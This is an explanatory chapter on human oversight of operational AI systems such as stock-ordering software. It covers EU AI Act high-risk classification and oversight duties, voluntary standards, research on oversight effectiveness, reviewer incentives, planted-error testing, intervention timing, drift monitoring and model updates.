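Acting on rumours is worthwhile in firm A if they are true more than about a third of the time, but in firm B only if they are true more than about two-thirds of the time. Firm A could therefore run a sound trial and correctly conclude that its planners should act on rumours, but if firm B copied the policy, it would lose about 10 on each override, even with equally skilled planners and the same information.

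## Human oversight: what is required and how to check that it works

A firm can work out from its own costs whether planners should override its ordering software. For some other systems, the law will require human oversight even where the software does better alone. In both cases, the person named as overseer may fail to notice a bad decision or be unable to stop it in time.

### Which operational systems the law covers

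The EU's 2024 AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Stand-alone software is high-risk if its use is on a fixed list. Three of the listed uses matter for operational decisions: managing workers, keeping critical infrastructure safe, and dispatching emergency services such as ambulances.

The list of high-risk uses covers those that could seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not include ordering stock or setting shop prices, and ordering 30 units too many rarely threatens any of these. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not.

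| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept shifts | Yes | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Software that assigns jobs by stated availability, a forklift permit or distance | Generally no | It uses only objective requirements of the job |
| App that suggests busy areas to couriers, who can ignore it without penalty | No | It does not allocate work |
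| Software that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Software that forecasts energy demand so that the grid runs efficiently | No | Other systems handle safety |

Software that fills a shift rota from the hours people said they could work is outside the high-risk category. If the firm adds a reliability score based on missed shifts, the software becomes high-risk. Having a manager approve every rota doesn't change this, because the classification depends on what the system is for. Splitting the software into modules doesn't change the classification either if their joint output shapes decisions about individuals.

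A firm could also become subject to these rules while trying to improve its stock planning. The high-risk list includes AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, so an AI tool that scores each planner's overrides could well be covered, even though the ordering software would not be.

The infrastructure category covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The draft guidelines limit it to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. Rail and aviation systems can come under the Act through product-safety law instead.

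Control-room assistants for power grids are hard to classify. The draft counts anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions on grid stability, but excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. An assistant that warns of an overload and proposes a remedy fits both descriptions. The draft dates from May 2026. Two months later, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that serves only efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

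### What the law requires, and from when

The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the developer of the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and spot malfunctions
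- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it
- stop the system safely.

*Article 26* requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A supermarket chain that buys a high-risk shift scheduler is a deployer. If it builds the scheduler itself from a general-purpose LLM, it becomes the provider (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). It must then write the technical documentation, assess the system's conformity and register it.

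As of December 2026, neither article applies. The July amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

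If a scheduler is already in use when the rules start to apply, they will cover it only once its design changes significantly. This gives firms a reason to keep an old model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Any firm that uses AI at work, even for ordinary stock planning, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, although it doesn't have to guarantee a particular level.

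### Voluntary standards

Firms outside the high-risk category can still follow voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings. For an ordering system, a firm might decide who can overrule the software (govern), work out whom a bad order could harm (map), track how many errors get past reviewers (measure), and set the conditions for switching the software off (manage).

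ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it, whereas NIST offers no certificate for its framework.

A certificate is evidence that the firm has a process for assigning and reviewing oversight. It is much weaker evidence that the planner on duty would catch an order for 2,400 units. A high-risk system that meets the EU's own harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act those standards cover, but the certificate does not provide that presumption.

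### Can people do what the rules expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

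Some field evidence supports Green. At Taobao, for example, quality did not improve when people supervised an AI customer-service agent. Jadad notes that where liability is high, teams sometimes use a human sign-off sheet to hide that AI led the decision.

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County is the best counterexample, because call workers there often disregarded incorrect scores. But they had their own information about each case, unlike a planner who sees only the software's number and an "approve" button.

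Other researchers accept much of the criticism and ask what an overseer would need. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) list four conditions: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Even with excellent training, a planner may lack self-control when exhausted, or have the wrong intentions when their bonus depends on sales.

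*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for requiring providers to enable people to be aware of automation bias without adequately addressing how design and context cause it. For example, a warning on the screen would do little to help the hotel manager who has 900 prices to review.

AI agents are harder to oversee because they take many steps between human checks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents require more than a human in the loop, and distinguish between auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. If an ordering agent negotiates with suppliers overnight while nobody is watching, the firm has to rely on limits set beforehand and an audit in the morning.

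### When a check costs more than the error

Suppose a firm's software gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, each error costs 2,000, and a human check costs 5 and always finds the error. Checking 1,000 decisions costs 5,000 and prevents one loss of 2,000, so the firm would save 3,000 by not checking. Checking every decision pays only if more than one in 400 is wrong or the average error costs more than 5,000. If reviewers miss a fifth of errors, the cost per error found rises from 5,000 to 6,250.

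This assumes that reviewers actually check. The firm usually can't see how carefully they read, only whether an error got through. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 decisions a month and would need 5 in pay to make each check worth the effort. The firm pays a monthly bonus unless an error gets through. A reviewer who approves everything unread still gets the bonus whenever the software makes no mistakes, which at this error rate is 37% of months. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by 63 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 5,000 / 0.63, or about 7,900, to make the effort worthwhile.

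| Share of decisions that are wrong | Loss per month without checks | Effort of checking everything | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 52,500 |

The last row shows how strong the contracting paradox of Bastani and Cachon (2025) can become. The software is so reliable that a reviewer who checks nothing would still keep the bonus nine months in ten. Even if each error cost 100,000, and checking therefore prevented an average loss of 10,000 a month for 5,000 of effort, the bonus would cost the firm more than the checking saved.

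Paying reviewers for each error they catch would be cheaper on average. But it would give every reviewer a reason to report errors that don't exist, and at an error rate of one in 1,000, a diligent reviewer would earn no bonus in more than a third of months.

A few very costly errors can make checking worthwhile again. Suppose that of 100 errors in 100,000 decisions, 98 cost 2,000 each and two cost 500,000 each. The average error now costs 11,960. Checking every decision costs 500,000 and prevents losses of 1,196,000, for a net gain of 696,000.

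If both of the disastrous errors are among the largest 1% of orders, the firm can do even better by checking only those orders, which costs 5,000 and prevents losses of at least 1,000,000. A guardrail that automatically holds very large orders for review would do this.

Past records and small pilots may contain no such errors, so the firm has to estimate the worst plausible loss from what the software can do, such as the largest order it can send, as well as from what has gone wrong so far.

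### Planted errors

A firm can show an auditor that it meets a checklist, using documents such as training records and job descriptions, or it can test empirically whether overseers catch mistakes. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), simple checklists may miss ineffective oversight, while empirical tests take more resources and depend on the context.

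The most direct test is to slip known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work and intercept any they approve. Airports do something similar when scanners add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Planting errors also reduces the bonus needed to get reviewers to read the decisions. With ten planted errors among the month's 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who reads nothing is certain to lose the bonus, so about 5,000 is enough, however reliable the software is.

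The main result is the detection rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Estimating it takes a reasonable sample. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. A reviewer who rejects every decision would catch every planted error, so the firm should also count how many correct decisions reviewers changed.

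The errors have to resemble real ones. Almost anyone would notice an order for 2,400 units of a product that sells 100 a week. An order for 117 in a promotion week looks normal, and only a planner who knows about the promotion can catch it. The firm should report results for the two kinds separately, because a good average could hide a failure on the kind that matters more. It should also spread the errors out, since several in one morning would put everyone on alert.

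### Time, power and a way to carry on

Catching an error is useful only if there is still time to act. Suppose the software sends a bad order at 6:00 and the supplier's lorry leaves at 10:00. The planner starts at 8:30, takes 20 minutes to get to that order and another 15 to reach the only manager who can cancel it, so the cancellation goes through at 9:05. If that manager is in a meeting until 10:00, the lorry leaves with the order. A firm should run this exercise several times and record how often people finish before the deadline, because an average time can look safe even if a third of attempts fail. Supervisors who have lost track of the situation will need longer than those who expect the test.

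The exercise also tests whether the overseer has real power. The firm should ask the most junior person on a night shift to stop the system without calling anyone, then check whether orders already in the queue stop too. Formal authority may mean little if people expect blame for rejecting the AI's advice, so the firm can also look at what happened to the last person who stopped the system.

Article 14 refers to a halt in a "safe state", and which state is safe depends on the system. A pricing system can usually freeze its current prices for a day. If an ordering system stops, shops start running out of fresh food within days, so a safer state might be to repeat last week's orders until somebody takes over.

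When the software is stopped, people have to do the work themselves, and the volume of work may limit them more than their skill. Suppose the software places 5,000 orders a day and ten planners can each place 200 by hand. Together they can place only 2,000, however good each order is. The firm needs a list of which products come first and a simple rule for the rest, and it should test both before a real outage. If planners cannot keep the shops supplied, nobody will dare to stop the software, even with the authority to do so.

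### Watching for drift

Drift is a gradual change in the data, the model or people's behaviour that invalidates earlier test results. It is easy to miss because no single week looks unusual.

In the ordering example, weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20. Suppose average demand has slipped from 100 to 95. By the usual standards, detecting this from one product's sales would take about

(2.8 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 125 weeks.

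If forecasts for 100 similar products had all worsened by the same amount and their errors were independent, the firm would collect the same evidence in just over a week. It would take longer in practice, because events such as a cold spell affect many products at once. Pooling still helps a great deal, so firms should track forecast errors by product group as well as for each product.

Results arrive late when deliveries take weeks, so the firm should also monitor the input data. A jump in missing sales records or in products without a price is visible the same morning, long before it affects profit.

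Changes in people's behaviour are harder to interpret. If planners overrode 8% of orders in January and only 2% in September, the software may have improved, or the planners may have stopped checking carefully. Planted errors help to distinguish the two. If planners still catch 90% of them, better software is the more likely explanation. If they now catch only half, they have probably stopped checking carefully.

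### When an update calls for new tests

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can improve an AI's accuracy but reduce the team's performance if the new errors do not match what users have learned to expect.

Suppose the old model gets 50 orders in 1,000 wrong, all for new products. Planners have learned to check orders for new products and catch 45 of the errors, so five bad orders go out. The new model gets 30 wrong, ten for new products and 20 for familiar ones. Planners catch nine of the ten but none of the 20, because they never check orders for familiar products, so 21 bad orders go out.

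Before an update, the firm can run the old and new versions on last month's data and look at the orders where they differ. This shows where the software's behaviour has changed and what to tell planners. How much more testing the update needs depends on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Same model, retrained on recent data | Replay test and stress cases |
| New model or new LLM version | Replay test, stress cases, planted errors and a short trial with planners |
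| New screen, explanation or approval rule | Planted errors and time to intervene |
| New products, shops or suppliers | Shadow mode there, followed by a trial |
| New reviewers, or many more decisions for each reviewer | Planted errors and an outage exercise |

If retraining changes a large share of orders, the firm should treat the result as a new model.

Vendors sometimes replace the LLM behind a product without the customer firm choosing the update. The firm's contract should require notice of changes and let it stay on the old version until it has finished testing. For a high-risk system, the firm should also check whether the update significantly changes the design, since after December 2027 that could end an older system's exemption from the Act.
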